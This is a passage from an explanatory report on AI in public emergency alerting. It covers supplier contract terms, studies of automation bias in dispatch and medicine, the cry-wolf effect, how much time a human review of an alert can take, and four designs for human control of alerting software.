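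A county has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that public bodies often leave suppliers to decide how people and AI will work together. They propose turning each principle into a requirement and then into three types of clause. A mandatory requirement sets the minimum, an evaluation criterion helps the buyer compare bids, and an acceptance condition states how the buyer will verify the result before the system goes into use. In their example, staff can override every AI recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

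The same method works for a supplier outage. The principle is that the county must be able to warn people even if the supplier fails. The mandatory requirement might read, "Staff can send a wireless alert without using any system that the supplier operates." Bidders could earn extra points for a quicker switch to the backup. The acceptance condition would be passing the 15-minute night drill, and the county would withhold the final payment until then.

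Abbasi and colleagues warn that an override can exist but be unusable because the interface is poor or there is too little time. They therefore want the people who will use the system to test it in realistic scenarios. Their proposal is conceptual, and they leave it to later research to test whether such contracts work better.

The terms below would address the supplier failures in the earlier cases. The periods are again only suggestions.

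| Term | What the contract could require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Second sending route | A route to IPAWS that shares no server or login with the main product | Some CodeRED customers lost phone calls and wireless alerts together |
| Data export | The county can download its contacts, zones and templates at any time, in a format that other products can read | A county cannot change supplier quickly without its list of residents |
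| Recent backups | Daily backups, with a trial restoration twice a year | Crisis24 restored data that was more than seven months old |
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice of any change to an AI model or its thresholds, with the right to test and postpone it | Earlier test results may not apply to the new version |
| Incident disclosure | Notice within 24 hours of any break-in or serious fault, including one at another customer | Weld County waited days for an explanation from its supplier |
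| Drills without the product | Two a year, with the supplier's help if needed | Staff may know only one company's software |

The requirement to give notice of changes needs an exception for urgent security repairs, since a month's delay would leave a known weakness open to attackers. The supplier could install such a repair at once, tell the county the same day and support a retest.

The most useful part of the disclosure term is probably the requirement that suppliers disclose faults found at other customers, though they may resist it. When a Los Angeles County employee complained that an alert for several zones had gone to only one, every other county with the same software had reason to want to know about it. The 2019 law requires FEMA to report false alerts to Congress within 15 days, but that requirement would not cover a fault that staff noticed and worked around.

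Contract terms that the county can act on alone protect it better than promises the supplier would have to keep during its own crisis. A bankrupt company will not provide a data export, and a penalty payment does not get a warning out. A local copy of the data and a tested second route for sending warnings would still work. None of these terms helps with products that a county does not buy, such as Google's earthquake alerts or Apple's crash detection.

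### The cost to small communities

If every rural county had to run seven tests and negotiate six special terms, suppliers might raise their prices, and some counties, already short of money, would postpone or cancel the purchase. Their residents would then have no local alerts, which could easily be worse than alerts from imperfect software.

Delaying a system for testing can do more harm than good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a county without any alerting system faces a serious disaster once in 20 years. If testing takes three months, there is a 1.25% chance that the disaster comes before the system is ready. An untested product would stay in use for ten years and fail in one disaster out of 20. The chance of such a failure over the ten years is about 2.5%, so testing is worth the delay only if it prevents more than half of these failures. The delay is less risky if somebody else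 can send alerts in the meantime. A county with an old system can keep it running during the tests, as Riverside County did, and the main cost of the delay is then a second subscription.

Counties would spend less if they shared testing. A fault in the product is usually the same everywhere, so one laboratory can test for it on behalf of every buyer. If the first six tests together cost $60,000, 100 counties running them separately would spend $6 million, while sharing one set would cost each county $600. FEMA's certification programme could do this for the whole country, but a group of states could start sooner by testing each version and publishing the results. Each county would still have to run its own outage drill, which tests its staff and backup and should require little more than an evening's work.

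A state could go further and run the alerting service itself, with trained staff on duty all night and enough buying power to insist on the terms above. California sent Los Angeles County's alerts for about three weeks after the false alert. Local officials would still have to decide whom to warn, since state staff may not know which road floods first, and passing their request to the state would take time. A single failure could also stop alerts across the whole state, so the service would need a second product from another supplier. South Carolina's emergency agency, for example, reached IPAWS through CodeRED, as many local authorities did.

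Federal grants could pay for a shared laboratory or a state service. DHS expects to divide its $48 million for warning systems into five to ten awards of $2 million to $10 million each, which is far more than a small county would need for its own software. DHS could also require recipients to publish their test results, so that counties too small to run their own tests could see which products had failed.

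## When a human decision improves an escalation, and when it does not

Better tests and contracts can make alerting software more reliable, but someone still has to decide which of its actions should wait for a human decision. The table compares ten earlier failures.

| Case | Time available | Who or what decided | Kind of error | Could a person have caught it? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
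| Kenneth Fire alert, Los Angeles County | Minutes | An employee approved the alert, then software changed its area | False alarm | Not from the screen | Partly, with a correction about 20 minutes later |
| Turkey earthquake, 2023 | Up to 35 seconds | Software | Missed alert | Not in time | No |
| Nevada earthquake alert, 2025 | Seconds | Software | False alarm | Not in time | Partly, minutes later |
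| Crash calls from ski slopes | About 20 seconds | The phone, unless its owner stopped it | False alarm | Yes, if the owner noticed | Partly, if the dispatcher reached the owner |
| Kenwood High School | Minutes | Reviewers cancelled the alert, but the principal passed it on | False alarm | Yes, and three people did | No, police had already handcuffed a student |
| Police exercise in Waco | No deadline | An app | False alarm | Yes, by phoning the police | Partly, with a correction |
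| Hurricane Isaias graphic | Hours | An official using a chatbot | Inaccurate warning | Yes, a meteorologist did after publication | Partly, with a correction |
| Kerr County flood | Hours | Nobody at first, then the emergency manager | Missed alert | Yes, had someone been awake | No |
| West Altadena | Hours | Fire commanders | Missed alert | Probably, from 911 reports | No |
| Valencia flood | Hours | Regional officials | Missed alert | Yes, from river readings | No |

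Software had to decide alone in the two earthquakes. In the three disasters that left hours to decide, people decided late or were not there. The table contains only failures, so it cannot show whether people or software fail more often. It does show that there is usually time to correct a false alarm, but nobody can undo a missed alert.

### Context, responsibility and surprise

In *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management*, Shams reviews 27 works and concludes that AI should assist emergency managers without replacing them, because it lacks empathy, moral reasoning and the ability to adapt to context. Shams acknowledges that most of the research is conceptual or relies on simulations, so the review is more useful for the arguments for human control than for evidence supporting them.

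One argument is that people know things no sensor measures. The Waco police knew that officers were rehearsing a shooting, and Kenwood's reviewers could see that a student was not holding a gun. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), dispatchers of critical-care ambulance teams were reluctant to let an algorithm suggest whom to send. They thought human oversight would mean little unless the person responsible had reviewed the information from the call. At a minimum, they wanted to see the algorithm's reasoning and whether its evidence came from a paramedic, a patient or a bystander.

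An official has this advantage only if the information arrives. In Altadena, 911 callers reported fire west of Lake Avenue long before the commanders believed it was there. In the Kenneth Fire alert, the employee knew the right area, but that knowledge did not help once the software had replaced the area.

Another argument for a human decision is that somebody must answer to the public. An official can explain a decision and lose office over it, but a program cannot. However, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The Los Angeles County employee was in that position. According to Los Angeles County, its rules did not make clear who was responsible for issuing orders in the Eaton Fire, and reviewers found staffing at its emergency office "fundamentally inadequate". Two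 years after the flood in Valencia, the courts are still working out who was responsible.

An official can also be accountable without approving each message. They can choose in advance the river level that triggers an alert, publish that choice and answer for the results.

People may also notice that a situation is unlike anything the designers expected. A seismologist would have doubted the magnitude of 9.9 in Japan's false alarm. But they also interpret strange events based on what they already believe. Commanders in Altadena believed they had already warned every threatened area, and officials in Valencia focused on a dam while the Poyo rose.

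### Experiments in emergency work

Few trials have tested AI advice in real emergency services. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, found only one randomised trial among five studies of AI support for dispatch decisions.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in two Swedish regions. It covered 1,245 situations in which one ambulance came free while several low-priority patients were waiting. A model estimated each patient's risk from the nurses' notes and the answers to scripted questions. In about half of the situations, chosen at random, the dispatcher saw which patient the model ranked highest before deciding with the nurses who would get the ambulance.

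The ambulance went first to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations when dispatchers had the model's advice, compared with 62.5% when they did not. Random choices would have achieved 55.7%. Sickness was judged by vital signs that crews measured later. The difference between having the advice and not having it was only just statistically significant, and some dispatchers may have repeated the random draw to get the advice.

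Staff followed the model 80.9% of the time. If they had always followed it, 72.2% of the ambulances would have gone to the sickest patient. This implies that when staff overruled the model, its choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. Dispatchers in Copenhagen also failed to act on some correct alerts, so ignoring a correct system is a danger as well as automation bias.

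The Swedish result does not justify removing the dispatchers, because their judgment also shaped which cases the model handled. Before the random draw, they had set aside situations in which distance or conditions at the scene should decide, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. Their knowledge of context helped them choose which decisions suited the model, but it seems to have been less useful for overruling the model afterwards.

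In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 trauma clinicians heard reports of about a minute and a half on simulated patients. They then had 30 more seconds to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Clinicians who saw a case summary and a recommendation were right about 64% to 68% of the time, compared with about 55% without support. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions. They switched to a wrong answer after seeing it in only two of these, although in six others they had not yet answered and then gave a wrong answer.

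Many of the clinicians had decided before any recommendation appeared. In a third of the decisions with recommendations, they had already moved on to the next patient. A late software warning may therefore do little harm when it is wrong, because it has little influence.

### When wrong advice does more damage

In a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, wrong advice had a much larger effect. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

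After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases with wrong advice, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

Accuracy fell even more steeply in an experiment with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

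*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) with AI advice. In another 29 assessments, the advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The order of work may explain part of the difference. The tumour experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, and most of the trauma clinicians had also answered before seeing a recommendation. Earlier research cited in the trauma study found that people who commit to an answer first are less likely to accept advice, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them miss good advice. Trauma clinicians still gave the wrong answer in 69 of the 203 decisions where a correct recommendation appeared in time.

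The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. An alerting program should therefore make a draft as easy to edit or reject as to approve. Among the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. The evidence for automation bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because online volunteers had little reason to check carefully.

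Military training may also help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants chose an answer within seconds, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their minds. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, as it was about half the time, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, so training may not be the only reason they did better.

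Kahn and her colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is probably not good evidence of widespread distrust of AI. Their totals closely match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed. Keeping a correct answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

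None of the aircraft results shows how people behave when the software fails to raise an alarm, which matters more for missed alerts. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested language models on cases in which the National Weather Service had issued a real alert. When the models had no alert data, 26 of 69 answers (37.7%) were falsely reassuring. These answers described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, though none denied that an alert existed. An official who relied on such an answer would have no draft alert to approve or reject, so an approval step would give no protection.

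### Override rates and planted errors

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own tests. A public agency could likewise test the people who approve its alerts.

The override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that people reject, is the easiest measure, but on its own it is little evidence of whether they reject the right ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft alerts contain a serious error. One officer rejects 20 drafts, including 18 of the faulty ones. Another rejects 20 drafts at random and on average catches fewer than one faulty draft. Both have an override rate of 2%. A low rate may mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the drafts. Sweden's 19% was too high for that model and those patients.

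Agencies should therefore count separately how many bad drafts people stop and how many good ones they block. In the Swedish data, the screen marked the model's more confident choices, which were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the others, but staff followed both kinds about equally often. Someone looking only at the overall override rate could not have seen that staff were ignoring useful information.

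Real errors may be too rare to count, so an agency can plant some. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. An alerting agency could mix in drafts that name the wrong river or cancel an alert that is still in force. The software must stop these drafts from reaching the public even if the officer approves them. The test should also include correct but urgent drafts, since an officer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

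If an officer catches 54 of 60 planted errors, the officer's true detection rate is probably between 80% and 95%. The rate could be lower on ordinary days, because people look harder when they expect errors. A test with planted errors also cannot reveal a fault that arises after approval, as in the Kenneth Fire alert.

Agencies should use the results to improve screens and training, instead of punishing staff. Staff who are rewarded only for fast approvals will favor speed over careful review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers.

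### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Officials sometimes hold back a warning because they fear that people will ignore the next one if nothing happens. The evidence for this "cry-wolf" effect is mixed. Much of it concerns American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which were false alarms in the early 2010s.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using records that begin in 1986. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that in the south-eastern states, the actual false-alarm rate in a participant's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Participants' beliefs about the rate were also unrelated to the actual rate, and those who thought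 it was high were more likely to act.

Both results have weaknesses. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons. Studies that ask people how they respond depend on honest and accurate answers. Experiments avoid the problem of differences between places, but their participants do not risk losing a home. One experiment at the University of Washington found that false alarms made people less willing to follow warnings, according to PreventionWeb.

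Even a small drop in compliance after a false alarm could change when an official should order an evacuation. In the imagined California town, a timely evacuation averts losses of $40 million and costs $400,000. Suppose that one false alarm cuts the share of people who obey the next real order from 80% to 78%. That order would avert $1 million less in losses. Counting this cost more than triples the threshold for warning, from a 1% chance of fire to about 3.4%, but a 10% chance would still justify a warning.

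Good data on how people behaved after the 2025 alerts are scarce. According to GovTech, California lawmakers said at a hearing that the false alerts in Los Angeles County had led people to switch alerts off or dismiss later ones, but the report gives no count. Google's survey after the April 2025 earthquake near Istanbul asked people whether they would trust the next alert, not what they did when it came. LABarometer (2025) surveyed 1,360 adults in Los Angeles County in February and March 2025, and a panel of this kind could follow the same people through the next fire.

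False alarms also affect the officials who send warnings. The day after the Kenneth Fire alert, with fires still burning, Janice Hahn, an elected county supervisor, called on the county to "disable the emergency alert system" until it understood the fault (*Hahn Urges Fix for Critical Emergency Alert System* (2025)). Switching the system off without a replacement would have put ten million people at risk of missing alerts. The county moved its alerts to the state's system instead.

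UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be transparent about false alarms, because this can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its sender.

### How much time a review can take

Human approval is affordable when there is still time for people to protect themselves after the review:

review time + sending time < warning time left − time people need to act

The warning time starts when the evidence reaches the reviewer's screen and ends when the danger reaches the people who need the alert. Review time includes finding and waking the person who must approve. The examples below use these assumptions:

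- **Earthquake:** The nearest people whom an alert could help are 50 km away, the damaging waves travel at 3.5 km a second, and detection takes 4.5 seconds.
- **Flash flood:** A gauge upstream shows a dangerous rise 45 minutes before the water reaches the town, and people need 20 minutes to wake up and get to higher ground.
- **Wildfire:** The fire is six miles away and advances at one mile an hour, and the neighbourhood needs two hours to empty.

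| Hazard | Warning time left | Time people need | Sending time | Longest affordable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Flash flood | 45 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Wildfire | 6 hours | 2 hours | 25 minutes | 3 hours 35 minutes |

Nobody can usefully check an earthquake alert in four seconds. For people 100 km away, the check could take up to 18 seconds, but if one decision covers everybody, the people closest to the earthquake set the limit. A flood alert leaves time to look at a second gauge or phone somebody near the river, provided the duty officer is awake. If it takes 25 minutes to find that officer, there is no longer time to wait for approval.

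The seemingly ample time for review in the wildfire case depends heavily on the wind. If the fire moves twice as fast, the longest review that still leaves time for a full evacuation falls to 35 minutes. If it moves three times as fast, there is too little time for a full evacuation even without a review. Officials should therefore use a pessimistic estimate of the warning time and recalculate as conditions change.

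The rule can also show that it is already too late to evacuate everyone. The fire reached Paradise 84 minutes after it was first reported. If the town had needed two hours to empty, even an instant alert would not have given everyone enough time. In such cases, officials should send the alert at once and direct people who cannot get out to the safest place nearby.

People also need time to notice an alert. Graham lists silenced notifications and switched-off phones among the reasons alerts failed to reach people in Paradise. A review that seems short enough may also end after the phone network has failed. According to Fortune (2025), Susan Lee Streets had received no alert for her neighbourhood when she left west Altadena at about 10 p.m., after losing power and mobile reception. An alert approved an hour later could not have reached her phone there.

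### Four designs for human control

Requiring human approval for every public alert is the most familiar design. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, published by Domestic Preparedness, emergency management specialists Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello come close to proposing this. They imagine a flash flood in which an AI forecasting system alerts residents directly and a navigation app guides them around flooded roads while officials are still meeting. They fear conflicting instructions and want emergency managers to validate the predictions and coordinate the message first.

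Their concern is reasonable, because the app could send drivers towards a road that the police have closed. But the residents in the scenario are already leaving. If the system had waited for the meeting to end, they might still have been at home when the water came, as people were in Valencia. Requiring human approval every time also fails when the official is asleep, when the danger is seconds away, and when the screen shows something different from what the software will send.

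A second design lets software act alone within narrow limits. The US Geological Survey and Google already do this for earthquakes. A county could do the same for one flood-prone ravine. The software could alert only certain streets, use only wording staff wrote in advance, and let the message expire after an hour unless somebody renewed it.

Such limits contain the harm from a false alarm but do not help when an alert is missed. In Turkey, Google's system followed its rules but sent its strongest warning to almost nobody. The limits must also include a check for shared sensor faults like those in Nevada.

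Software can also start preparations automatically while a person decides whether to give orders to the public. Some earthquake systems already open firehouse doors. During a flood, software could wake the duty officer, draft the alert and call in bus drivers. None of the sources discussed here proposes this as a general policy for public warnings. However, the ambulance dispatchers were reluctant to let an algorithm suggest whom to send, which points towards a similar division of work.

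This design can fail if someone acts on an alert sent only for awareness, as the principal did with the gun alert at Kenwood. Preparing for every alarm would also soon exhaust the duty officer if the detector raised a needless one about every four days, as in the earlier example. And if nobody approves the order, residents will not know to leave even though the buses are ready.

The remaining design is a human veto with a deadline, in which the system acts unless a person stops it in time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens include this design in their scale of automation but do not prescribe it for public alerts. Apple uses it for crash detection. Its main weakness is that the person may not notice the prompt, as happened with skiers who could not hear their phones. An officer who is wrongly confident that a real warning is false can also stop it.

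A veto is useful only if the countdown is long enough for a real check and short enough for people to act afterwards. The timing rule gives the countdown's maximum length, which is 20 minutes in the flood example.
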